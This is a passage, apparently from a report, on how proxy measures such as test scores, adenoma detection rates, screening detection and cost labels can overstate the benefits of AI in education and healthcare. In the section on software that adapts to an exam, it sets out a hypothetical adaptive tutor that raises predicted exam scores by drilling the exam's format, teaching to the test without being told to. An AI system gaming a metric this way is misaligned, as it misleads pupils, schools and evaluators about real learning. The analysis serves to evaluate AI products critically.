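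Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that the evidence does not support the main claims of the paper it critiques. Only about 15 per cent of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40 per cent of those had only one session. The assistant had a tutoring mode that guided students towards an answer, but only two instructors had it switched on at the end of term, and for everyone else the assistant just answered questions.

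A short calculation shows why low use matters so much. Suppose the assistant harmed only the students who used it, and they made up 15 per cent of the group. To pull the whole group's average down by 0.37 SD, each user would have to lose

0.37 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 2.5 SD,

enough to move an average student into the bottom 1 per cent. For participation, the loss would be 6 SD. The share of users may have been different in the sections that produced these estimates, but it would have to be several times higher to make the figures believable.

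Access might have affected students who never opened the assistant. An official chatbot could, for example, have made them feel freer to use ChatGPT for their coursework. Liu and colleagues warn that the wider AI environment complicates their results. The results could also be due to chance, because the trial had thousands of students but only 15 instructors in each group, and instructors differ in how strictly they mark and how much work they put online. A few strict markers in the same group could lower its average grade.

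Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that the university's provost, who requested the study, sees no clear findings in it and is holding back a wider release. The trial is weak evidence that using the assistant lowers grades, but good evidence that few students take up an optional assistant and that those who do mostly want quick answers. About 74 per cent of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, and 0.7 per cent sought feedback on the student's own work.

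### Other studies that took the tool away

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford published a review of research on generative AI in education. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers they collected met their standard for testing cause and effect. An earlier edition in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) had found 20 such papers and concluded that AI improves students' work while they have it but has mixed effects once they no longer have it. The later review supports this and also found that students tend to learn more when AI explains material or guides practice than when it does the work for them, although neither use helps consistently.

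Several of the 52 studies found that the benefit of AI help with a task did not carry over to unaided work. Chen and colleagues (2025) gave American university students an AI tutor for a semester of discrete mathematics. The students' homework improved significantly, but their unaided exam scores did not. In a trial by Barcaui (2025), Brazilian business students who prepared a presentation with ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours on it, while those who worked without ChatGPT spent 5.8 hours. The ChatGPT group scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later, perhaps simply because they had studied for less time.

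Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in ordinary use, using 3.2 million records from the maths platform ALEKS. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the word problems when unsupervised. On supervised questions, their odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by about 25 per cent relative to graph problems. The study was not randomised, but a general decline in students' ability can't easily explain the result, because it would have affected both kinds of problem.

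Other trials found gains that remained after students lost access to AI. Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked 211 American undergraduates to learn an unfamiliar technical topic. Those with AI knew more immediately afterwards and a week later, although the essays they then wrote without help were no better overall. Heldreth and colleagues (2026) found higher scores three to seven days later among 58 high school students who had used an AI-adapted textbook instead of a static digital one. The adapted version also had quizzes and feedback, so the trial can't show which feature helped. In a Sierra Leone trial that Google helped to run, pupils whose teachers used Google's Gemini in half their maths lessons for eight weeks gained 0.258 SD more than pupils with standard lessons.

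These results show that AI can produce real learning gains. They are weaker evidence that the gains last, because they cover only a week, and Walker and colleagues found no good evidence on longer retention. Withholding answers does not guarantee better learning either. Cao and colleagues (2026) found that American college students who immediately got the answer and an explanation did better on a later test than students whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints.

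The mixed picture contrasts with many published summaries of the field. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports that an audit found serious flaws in 39 such summaries, all favourable to AI. Averaging studies cannot correct for a weakness they share, so if most of them tested students who still had the tool, the average also describes aided performance.

### If the tool will always be there

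Some people object that unaided tests measure the wrong thing. Adults use calculators and spellcheckers at work, and a pupil who will always have an AI model may only need to perform well with one. On this view, the practice marks in the Turkish experiment were the real result and the exam was artificial.

The objection is sound for skills that matter only for what they produce, provided that the tool is reliable and the user can tell whether the result is acceptable. Formatting a bibliography is one example, and long division is another for an adult who can estimate the answer and notice a misplaced decimal point.

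The case for relying on the tool is weaker for skills that support other skills. A pupil who always has software to add fractions may struggle to follow an algebra lesson that assumes they can see why two fractions are equal. The case also fails where the tool is unavailable or too slow, as in a conversation in a foreign language. And someone who cannot do a task may be unable to check a machine's attempt at it. Bastani and colleagues compare this to flying, where American regulators advised pilots to limit their use of autopilot so that they would keep the skills they need when it fails. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4 did in 2023, so the concern about checking is somewhat weaker there, though it remains strong in work where errors are rare but serious.

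Measuring how well pupils work with an AI tool requires more than comparing them with pupils who work without it. Suppose pupils working with a chatbot score 85 on a test, pupils working alone score 60, and the chatbot working alone scores 90. The pupils with the chatbot gave better answers than those without it, but they scored five marks lower than the chatbot alone, so the result gives no reason to think they have learned to use it well. A test of that skill would have to include tasks on which a capable person using the tool does better than the tool alone.

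### Tests that fit the product

A score can mislead even when pupils take the test without help. An overaligned test matches what pupils practise in one product so closely that it favours them over pupils who learned the same subject another way.

Imagine that the fractions tutor teaches with shaded bars. Its makers write a 20-question test in which eight questions show shaded bars, while a national test of the same length has one. Before using the tutor, pupils get half of all questions right. Afterwards, they get 80 per cent of the shaded-bar questions right and do no better on the rest. If both tests have a standard deviation of four marks, the results are:

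| Test | Shaded-bar questions | Gain in marks | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | 8 of 20 | 2.4 | 0.60 SD |
| National | 1 of 20 | 0.3 | 0.08 SD |

The same pupils, with the same knowledge, show an effect eight times as large on the company's test. This gap can arise without cheating, because the tutor's developers think of fractions as shaded bars and wrote questions to match.

Cheung and Slavin (2016) compared effect sizes across 645 studies of reading, maths and science programmes, nearly all from before generative AI. According to the Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Methodological Features and Effect Sizes* (2021), effects were roughly twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests (about 0.40 SD against 0.20). Effects were also about twice as large in small studies as in large ones, and in published studies as in unpublished ones. These differences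 overlap because small studies are more likely to use tests made by the experimenters, so halving a result once for each difference would overcorrect it.

The gap does not prove that home-made tests are wrong. A six-week course on fractions may teach fractions well and still hardly affect a broad maths exam in which fractions are a small part. A narrower test would detect a real gain that the exam misses, but it is hard to tell such a test from one that is unfairly familiar to the pupils who took the course.

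*Mechanisms of Effect Size Differences Between Researcher Developed and Independently Developed Outcomes* looked at individual test questions, using 45 effect sizes from 30 studies. Effects were on average 0.24 SD larger on the researchers' own tests than on independently developed ones. Effects also tended to be larger when a programme helped much more with some questions than with others. Adjusting for this and for how the gains related to the questions' difficulty reduced the gap to 0.15 SD, so uneven gains of this kind seem to explain part of the gap but not most of it.

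*Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes a trial of an AI tutor with more than 6,000 middle school pupils in Hamilton County, Tennessee, the same district as the Khanmigo trial but with a different maths platform. A week after practising, pupils took a test of both practised and unpractised material. Walker and colleagues report that the tutor did not improve results overall, but that it did improve results on one practised question among pupils who had to answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on. If the researchers had tested only that question, they could have reported a success.

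### The clearinghouse rule and its limits

The What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's service for judging education research, rejects results from overaligned tests. For example, a reading test is overaligned if it contains passages that pupils in the programme have already read and the comparison group has not. The clearinghouse also requires that a test plausibly measure what it is supposed to, produce consistent results, and be given the same way to both groups. Walker and colleagues based their screening on these standards and included a check on alignment.

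The rule does not ban tests made by developers or researchers. In *Making Sense of Effect Sizes*, Wolf and Harbatkin (2023) studied whether such tests still give larger effects in the clearinghouse's own database. According to EdCentral, they covered 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes. Effects were larger when the test's makers had a possible stake in the programme. Study quality, the kind of pupils and how faithfully schools followed the programme did not explain the difference. Tests from makers with a possible stake and independent tests seemed to measure things that overlapped only slightly.

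Evidence for ESSA, a website that rates school programmes, excludes all tests made by a programme's researchers or developers. In a HuffPost article, one of the people behind the site defends this rule by saying that such tests "enormously overstate effect sizes". However, the rule also excludes some fair tests of narrow skills.

AI makes the clearinghouse's rule harder to apply. A reviewer can count the questions a test shares with a printed workbook, but an AI tutor that writes new questions for every pupil has no fixed set to compare with the test. One pupil may have practised a question almost identical to one on the test while another has not. To check, the reviewer would need the tutor's logs, which the company holds.

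A developer can also influence a result without changing the test. Wolf, Morrison and colleagues (2020), in *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies*, compared evaluations that developers had carried out or paid for with independent ones. In an early version of the analysis, benefits were about 70 per cent larger in the developers' studies. At that ratio, a programme with an effect of 0.10 SD in an independent study would show an effect of 0.17 SD in a developer's study.

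Kappan lists several possible reasons: developers may not publish disappointing results, may leave out pupils who are unlikely to benefit, or may write their own tests. Holding back a bad result to sell the product is gaming, but writing a test that suits one's own teaching method may be an honest mistake.

### How practice inflates a score

Independent tests also have a weakness, because schools and software companies can learn what is on them. A test is a sample, like an opinion poll. Daniel Koretz, a Harvard specialist in educational testing, explains this in *Measuring Up* (2008) with a vocabulary test of 40 words. Those words matter only because the share a student knows gives a good estimate of the student's whole vocabulary. If a teacher drills the 40 words beforehand, the score goes up but no longer shows how many other words the student knows.

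Score inflation is a rise in test scores larger than the rise in the knowledge the test samples. To see how it can happen without cheating, suppose a year's maths course has 100 topics of equal importance and the exam covers the same 40 every year. Pupils begin by knowing half of everything, so they score 50 per cent. Their teacher then moves lesson time to the topics that come up. Pupils now know 80 per cent of the tested topics but only 40 per cent of the others. The exam score is 80, while their knowledge of the course is

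(40 × 80 + 60 × 40) ÷ 100 = 56 per cent.

The score has risen by 30 points, but the pupils' knowledge has risen by only six. Score inflation is hard to see from inside a school because the pupils did learn something and the teacher worked hard to teach them.

Koretz distinguishes this shift of lesson time from coaching, which is teaching features of the test that have little to do with the subject. He cites a test-preparation book that told pupils in Massachusetts to memorise two common ratios for the sides of right-angled triangles, 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who recognises one of these ratios can get the mark without understanding Pythagoras's theorem, but would need the theorem to find the third side if the other two were 4 and 7.

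Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing on Achievement*, measured score inflation directly in a large American school district. When the district replaced its commercial test with a competitor's, third-grade maths scores fell by about half a school year, then recovered within a few years as teachers got used to the new test. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes. Pupils did about half a school year worse on it than earlier pupils had done when it was the official test, so the recovery had been largely specific to the new test.

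### Texas and the national test

The best-known case comes from Texas in the 1990s, when the state judged schools by the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills. Scores rose so quickly that politicians spoke of a miracle. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with Texan pupils' results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress. The federal government gives this test to a sample of pupils in every state, and schools face no penalty if their pupils do badly, so teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for it.

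Gains on the state test were several times as large as those on the national test. The state test also showed Black and Hispanic pupils rapidly catching up with White pupils, while the national test showed a large gap that had, if anything, widened slightly.

Texas had made some real progress. In fourth-grade maths, its pupils improved by more than the national average on the federal test, and another team at the same research institute, RAND, had praised the state's record only months earlier. The state and federal tests covered somewhat different material, so some difference in gains was to be expected. But the gains on the state test were several times larger, which is hard to attribute to content alone, and the state's figures were seriously misleading about the gap between groups.

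### Software that adapts to an exam

Jennings and Bearak (2014), in *Teaching to the Test in the NCLB Era*, studied individual questions on three American states' tests and found them predictable, with a few of the official learning goals accounting for a large share of the marks year after year. Pupils did better on questions about the goals that had been tested most often before, which suggests that teachers had noticed the pattern.

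A teacher may need several years to notice such a pattern, but an adaptive program could find it in weeks because it has data on every question that thousands of pupils have answered. Suppose the fractions tutor chooses each exercise to raise the pupil's predicted score on the state exam. If matching the exam's layout raises that prediction faster than explaining why a method works, the program will choose more exercises with that layout, even if nobody has instructed it to teach to the test. A language model can then write endless questions in the same style with new numbers, so pupils never see a leaked question and a search for copied items finds nothing.

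Some practice with a test's format is useful. A child who has never dragged an answer across a screen may lose marks on a fractions test for that reason alone, and a few minutes of practice make the child's score more accurate. Further practice becomes a problem when it raises scores only on questions that look the same.

Coursemojo, an AI product that gives sixth-grade pupils feedback on their reading and writing during normal English lessons, has produced different results on different tests. Walker and colleagues include a study of 2,771 pupils by Schechter and colleagues (2025), in which users scored 10.5 points higher than other pupils on STAAR, the current Texas state test, and were more likely to pass it. There was no significant difference on MAP Growth, a commercial test that many American schools use.

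This could be small-scale score inflation. Alternatively, the state test may be closer to what pupils study in class, which is a legitimate reason for a larger gain, or the commercial test may not have been sensitive enough. The study was not randomised, and one pair of results is not enough to choose between these explanations. In a second study by the same team, with 2,045 pupils in Tennessee, Coursemojo users did better on both the state test and a separate commercial one, which is evidence against inflation being the only explanation.

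### Growth claims at Alpha School

Alpha School, a chain of private schools that began in Austin, Texas, makes some of the boldest claims for AI in education. It has advertised that its pupils learn at least twice as fast as others and score in the top 1 or 2 per cent nationally. Pupils spend about two hours a day on academic software that adapts to what they know. Adults called guides motivate them instead of teaching lessons, and afternoons are for workshops and projects.

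The evidence for Alpha's claims comes from MAP Growth, an independent test that pupils usually take two or three times a year. NWEA, which produces the test, publishes the typical growth for pupils in each grade with a given starting score. A school can divide its pupils' growth by that figure and describe a result of 2 as "twice as fast".

The ratio of actual to typical gains can make a moderate gain look dramatic. Suppose a 13-year-old gains eight points in a year when four is typical, and a seven-year-old gains 20 when 16 is typical. Each is four points ahead, but the older child has learned "twice as fast" and the younger one 1.25 times as fast. If scores at each age have a standard deviation of 16 points, both children are ahead by 0.25 SD. That would be an impressive effect for a school, but it sounds much smaller than doubling the speed of learning.

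National rankings need similar care, because school averages vary much less than individual pupils' scores. Suppose the standard deviation of school averages is 0.45 times that of pupils. A school whose average pupil is at the 84th percentile of pupils, one standard deviation above the mean, is then 1 ÷ 0.45 = 2.2 standard deviations above the average school. An average pupil in the top 16 per cent is therefore enough to put the school in the top 1 or 2 per cent of schools.

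Who enrols matters more than either calculation. Most Alpha campuses charge tens of thousands of dollars a year, and parents have chosen an unusual school that relies on children working independently. NWEA's growth figures adjust for a pupil's starting score, but not for family income, help at home or enthusiasm for this way of learning. Pupils who dislike it can leave, and a growth figure for a school year normally includes only those who took both tests.

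Pupils' effort on the test may also differ between schools. In an ordinary school, MAP Growth has few consequences for pupils, and some click through it quickly. Alpha rewards pupils for meeting academic goals. If the rewards make them try harder in spring than they did when they arrived in autumn, their measured growth reflects the extra effort as well as what they learned.

None of this shows that Alpha's pupils learn slowly, and individual practice at the right level, close adult attention and strong incentives could well produce large gains. But a family deciding whether to enrol needs to know how the same children would have done elsewhere, which they can't learn from a national average. Comparing scores with that average also can't separate the effect of the software from the effects of the guides, the rewards and the other pupils. The most convincing comparison would come from an oversubscribed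 campus that admitted children by lottery and then tested both those who won places and those who did not. Alpha does not appear to have published such a comparison.

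## Clinical proxies that AI can raise without better health

Clinical measures are often harder to inflate than test scores. When a doctor removes a growth from the bowel, a pathologist examines it under a microscope before anyone records it as precancerous, so software can't raise the count of precancerous growths just by flagging harmless tissue. But even an accurate measure can improve without patients becoming healthier. This can happen in colonoscopy, breast screening and tools that predict which patients need help, though the evidence on patient outcomes differs considerably between them.

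### Why colonoscopy relies on a detection rate

Most bowel cancers develop from polyps, small growths on the bowel's lining. In a colonoscopy, a specialist called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the bowel and removes polyps that could become cancerous, mainly adenomas. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

The adenoma detection rate became a standard measure of quality because it predicts patient outcomes. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, cite evidence that each one-percentage-point increase goes with a 3 per cent lower risk of bowel cancer after the examination. Professional societies expect a rate of at least 35 per cent.

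The adenoma detection rate is also much quicker to measure than cancer. One simulation, described below, predicts that 34 in 10,000 people will develop bowel cancer in the ten years after an ordinary colonoscopy, and 23 in 10,000 after one with AI. A trial would need about 37,000 people in each group and ten years of follow-up to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. It would need only about 600 people in each group to detect a rise in the adenoma detection rate from 37 to 45 per cent, and the results could be reported as soon as pathologists had examined the tissue removed.

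### What AI adds to the count

Computer-aided detection analyses the video during a colonoscopy and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues) summarises randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. In the table, "advanced" growths are those most likely to become cancer, usually because they are large or have more abnormal cells.

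| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that find an adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Examinations that find an advanced growth | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Examinations that find a harmless polyp | 28.8% | 34.0% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.12 | 0.13 |

AI helps endoscopists see adenomas they would otherwise overlook. In six of the trials, it cut the share of adenomas they missed from 35 to 16 per cent. But only about one in 20 of the extra adenomas was advanced, and the small increase in advanced adenomas could be due to chance. The increase in examinations that found an advanced growth of any type was statistically significant, however, so AI probably finds a few more dangerous growths along with many small ones.

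Small polyps matter much less than larger ones. A clinical expert told NICE, which advises England's National Health Service on treatments, that fewer than 0.1 per cent of polyps under 5 mm develop into cancer.

Hsu and colleagues' own trial shows the same pattern. They randomised patients at four Taiwanese hospitals whose detection rates were already high, and analysed 1,356 of them. The detection rate was 58.5 per cent with AI and 53.3 per cent without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Endoscopists using AI found 0.21 more adenomas per examination, of which 0.16 were no larger than 5 mm. There was no detectable difference in the advanced adenomas found.

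Some trials find little effect even on the rate itself. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, ten endoscopists with more than ten years' experience had a rate of 34.5 per cent with AI and 32.9 per cent without it.

### Why the older evidence may not apply

The evidence linking detection rates to later cancer predates AI. In NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), clinical experts explain that endoscopists with higher rates probably had better technique, which let them see more of the bowel. An endoscopist who looks behind every fold will find small adenomas, but also large ones and flat growths that are easy to miss, whereas AI can only mark what the camera already shows.

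The same rise in the detection rate could therefore mean different things for patients, depending on whether it came from careful technique or from software. To meet Prentice's strict definition of a surrogate, a given rate would have to imply the same risk of cancer in both cases, and nobody has shown that it does.

### One find is enough for the rate

The adenoma detection rate counts an examination as a success once the endoscopist finds one adenoma. Suppose that, of ten patients, five have no adenomas and the others have one, one, two, three and five. An endoscopist who removes all 12 has a detection rate of 50 per cent, and so does one who stops looking carefully after the first adenoma in each patient and leaves seven behind.

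The second endoscopist may be gaming the rate, or may lose concentration after finding a growth. AI may help in either case by marking the remaining growths, but acting on those marks does not raise the endoscopist's rate.

Counting adenomas per examination shows the difference, because the first endoscopist averages 1.2 and the second 0.5. But a 2 mm growth adds as much to the count as a 15 mm one, which makes AI look even better. In the pooled trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 22 per cent, the number of adenomas per examination by 34 per cent, and the number of advanced adenomas by about 8 per cent. NICE's committee therefore wants studies to report results by the size and type of growth.

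Finding more adenomas also affects patients, since guidelines use the number of adenomas to decide when someone should return. In the Taiwanese trial, 10.4 per cent of the AI group would have been due back after three to five years under American guidelines, compared with 7.2 per cent of the others.

### Same evidence, different verdicts

No trial has yet shown whether AI in colonoscopy prevents cancer. *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, a systematic review published in June 2026, found no evidence on later bowel cancers or deaths.

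Two guideline panels relied instead on a simulation of 100,000 people aged 60 to 69. Its predictions for the ten years after a colonoscopy, per 10,000 people, were:

| | Without AI | With AI | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 35 fewer to 17 more |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 10 fewer to 18 more |
| People needing follow-up examinations | 2,645 | 3,280 | 582 to 688 more |

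That is about 58 more people in follow-up for each cancer prevented. The benefit is also less certain than the burden, both because its range is wider and because the simulation estimated cancers from detection rates using the link seen in an earlier observational study. The simulation assumes that this link holds for AI, so it can't test whether it does.

The panels weighed this evidence differently. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, a 2025 guideline in *The BMJ*, made a weak recommendation against routine use, because the benefits were small and uncertain while many patients would probably have more examinations. The panel of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, whose position Bretthauer and colleagues set out, gave more weight to the chance of avoiding cancer and voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation in favour.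 The panels disagree mostly about how much inconvenience and worry a small chance of benefit justifies, so more trials of detection rates would do little to settle the disagreement.

In *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy*, the American Gastroenterological Association called the detection rate an important surrogate but made no recommendation for or against the systems. In March 2026 NICE allowed the health service to use six products for four years while their makers collect evidence, including rates of cancer after colonoscopy. Another American society, ASGE (2026), released draft guidance for comment in June.

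### Endoscopists without the software

AI may also change how well endoscopists work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres, in the three months before the centres introduced AI and the three months after. The endoscopists found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent), according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review.

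A fall of six points is large, but the study was not randomised. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else may have changed at the centres. The detection rate is also as incomplete a proxy here as in trials that favour AI, because it doesn't distinguish missed adenomas that were tiny from those that were advanced.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure leaves out the smallest growths but depends on the endoscopist's own estimate of size.

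| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced endoscopists while they had AI was statistically significant. They did not clearly keep the gain afterwards, and some performed few examinations in the last phase.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI in other examinations when their unaided detection rate fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The margins of error also overlap, so both results are compatible with a fall of roughly 11 to 24 per cent in experienced endoscopists' odds of detection.

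Deskilling could also make AI look more useful than it is. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 28 per cent of examinations before a clinic buys the software. Afterwards, they find adenomas in 28 per cent of examinations with the software and 22 per cent without it. Comparing the two later figures suggests that the software adds six percentage points, although nobody is better off than before and patients examined without it are worse off. Researchers can check for this by tracking the unaided group over time. In the Taiwanese trial, the unaided group's detection rate stayed steady, at 52.9 per cent in the first half and 53.7 per cent in the second.

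### Breast screening and the cancers it misses

In breast screening, the readily available proxy is the number of cancers that radiologists detect per 1,000 women. The number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment, is a measure closer to patients' health. Interval cancers tend to be more aggressive, and a screening method that misses fewer dangerous cancers should reduce their number.

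Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent and cancer detection rose by 29 per cent.

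Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results after two years of follow-up:

| Measure | Standard screening | Screening with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 89 | 75 |
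| Large interval cancers | 48 | 38 |
| Share of all cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI made interval cancers more than 20 per cent more common. The rate with AI was 0.88 times that of standard screening, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI met the criterion. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 with standard screening, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases".

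Unlike the colonoscopy trials, this result still supports detection as a proxy. Detection rose, and a measure closer to patients' health did not get worse and may have improved, even though radiologists did far less reading.

The rise in sensitivity is weaker support than it looks, because detected cancers are part of the calculation. Sensitivity is the number of cancers caught at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If AI had raised detection to 6.4 but left interval cancers at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to

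6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76) = 78 per cent.

About two thirds of the improvement would therefore have appeared even if just as many cancers had surfaced between screenings.

### Overdiagnosis

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms in a person's lifetime. Finding one is called overdiagnosis. The diagnosis is correct, but the patient goes through surgery or other treatment without benefit. Doctors can't tell which patients are overdiagnosed, because they treat nearly everyone and never see what would have happened without treatment.

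In the MASAI trial, AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light within two years. Some would have appeared at the next screening or later, and finding them early may have spared those women harsher treatment or saved their lives. Others might never have appeared, and the trial can't yet show how many belong to each group.

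The European panel thinks the extra cancers suggest real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The final results partly support this, since sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and raise more concern about overdiagnosis. But small invasive cancers can also grow slowly, so the extra detections could still include overdiagnosis.

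Longer follow-up would help distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis. If AI mainly finds cancers earlier, the number found in the standard group should catch up over later rounds of screening. A lasting excess in the AI group would suggest overdiagnosis. This comparison works only while the groups are screened differently, but many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI for everyone. Bulliard, a screening researcher in Lausanne, thinks reliable trial data on overdiagnosis in breast screening will never be available, and that researchers will have to estimate it from observational studies and models.

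Nobody has yet measured whether AI reduces deaths from breast cancer, and the software keeps changing. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial model, the older of which appears to be the one used in the MASAI trial. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had caught at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one, the share was 44.5 per cent, compared with 45.0 per cent for the older version. A developer who tested the update only on cancers caught at screening would report clear progress, although the model had not improved on interval cancers.

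### Past spending as a stand-in for need

Prediction tools can go wrong before anyone measures their results. A developer training one on past records has to choose a label, the recorded fact that the tool learns to predict. If the label is not what doctors need to know, predicting it more accurately doesn't help.

The best-known example is the Optum software that used cost to represent need. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied its scores for nearly 50,000 patients at a large hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent automatically became candidates for a programme of extra care.

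The software predicted cost well. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But at the programme's cut-off score, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic conditions than White patients. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, so the software ranked them as healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically identified as candidates from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

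They then trained their own models on the same records with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions. They also worked with the software's maker on a label combining health and cost, which reduced the bias, measured in excess chronic conditions, by 84 per cent.

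Cost is a good label for an insurer forecasting next year's spending, but it failed here because the hospital used the forecast to decide who needed help. The software would have passed an audit that checked only whether it predicted cost accurately for both groups.

### Labels that happen to be in the records

Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues (2025), in *Burying the Lead*, looked for the same problem in ten published designs for clinical tools that learn from the text of patients' records. In three of them, the label did not match the clinical goal:

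| Clinical goal | What the tool learned to predict |
|---|---|
| Sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by the hospital's criteria | How staff had sorted them in the past, which did not always follow the criteria |
| Find depression that doctors miss in cancer patients | Depression that doctors had recorded |
| Choose the best treatment for lower back pain | The treatment to which patients had been referred |

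The depression tool shows how such a label can defeat a tool's purpose. Suppose 150 of 1,000 cancer patients are depressed and doctors have recorded it in 60. A model that reproduces the records perfectly flags those 60 and scores 100 per cent for accuracy, but it misses all 90 patients it was meant to find. A better model that also flagged some of the 90 would score lower, because each would count as a false alarm against the records.

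The developers discussed these problems openly. They kept the labels because the right data did not exist or would have taken too long to create. Labelling back pain treatments properly, for example, would require following patients long enough to see who recovered. The teams carried on because the data still served other goals, such as saving staff time or testing a new technique. Kernahan and colleagues point out that the summaries of the three papers made the limitations hard to see. One summary described the tool as suggesting "optimal treatments", though the team had no data on which treatments worked.

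Ten papers are too few to show how common the problem is, and the researchers could judge each label only from what its developers had published. But the cause of the mismatch is widespread. Health services keep records to treat patients, send bills and book appointments, so the records contain much more about what the services did than about who needed help and didn't get it. The same bias affects how health systems judge AI after they buy it. According to LSE's *Health systems are pouring billions into AI* (2026), the best-demonstrated benefits so far include time saved on paperwork and more appointments, while effects on patients' health remain largely unmeasured.

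### When a proxy is good enough

A proxy is a reasonable basis for a decision when the causal pathway from proxy to outcome is known, earlier trials show that treatments that improve the proxy also improve the outcome, and waiting to measure the outcome would harm patients. Blood pressure meets all three conditions for new drugs that work much like existing ones.

Colonoscopy with AI only partly meets the first condition. Removing adenomas prevents cancer, but the extra ones AI finds are mostly very small, and it is unclear how much removing those helps. No trial has yet linked increased detection from AI to fewer cancers. If the simulation is right, however, a country that performs 500,000 suitable colonoscopies a year would miss the chance to prevent about 2,200 cancers by waiting four years for that evidence before using the software. If the extra detections do not prevent cancer, using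 the software during those four years would put about 127,000 more people into follow-up for no benefit.

NICE's approach suits this kind of uncertainty because the health service can use the software now and withdraw it later. The approach depends on the companies collecting the cancer data, and NICE plans to check on them every year. Four years may be too short to see much difference in cancer rates, but it is long enough to find out whether AI increases the detection of advanced growths in ordinary practice.

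The case for using AI is stronger in breast screening, because the MASAI trial has already measured interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds) as well as detection. AI also reduces the workload of radiologists, who are in short supply, so delaying its adoption has a downside even if it prevents no additional deaths.

Using past spending as a proxy for need had three problems. A patient's costs depend on access to care as well as on illness. No trial had shown that selecting patients by predicted cost improved their health. And a better measure, the number of chronic conditions, was already available in the same records.

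## Paying AI health services by measured outcome

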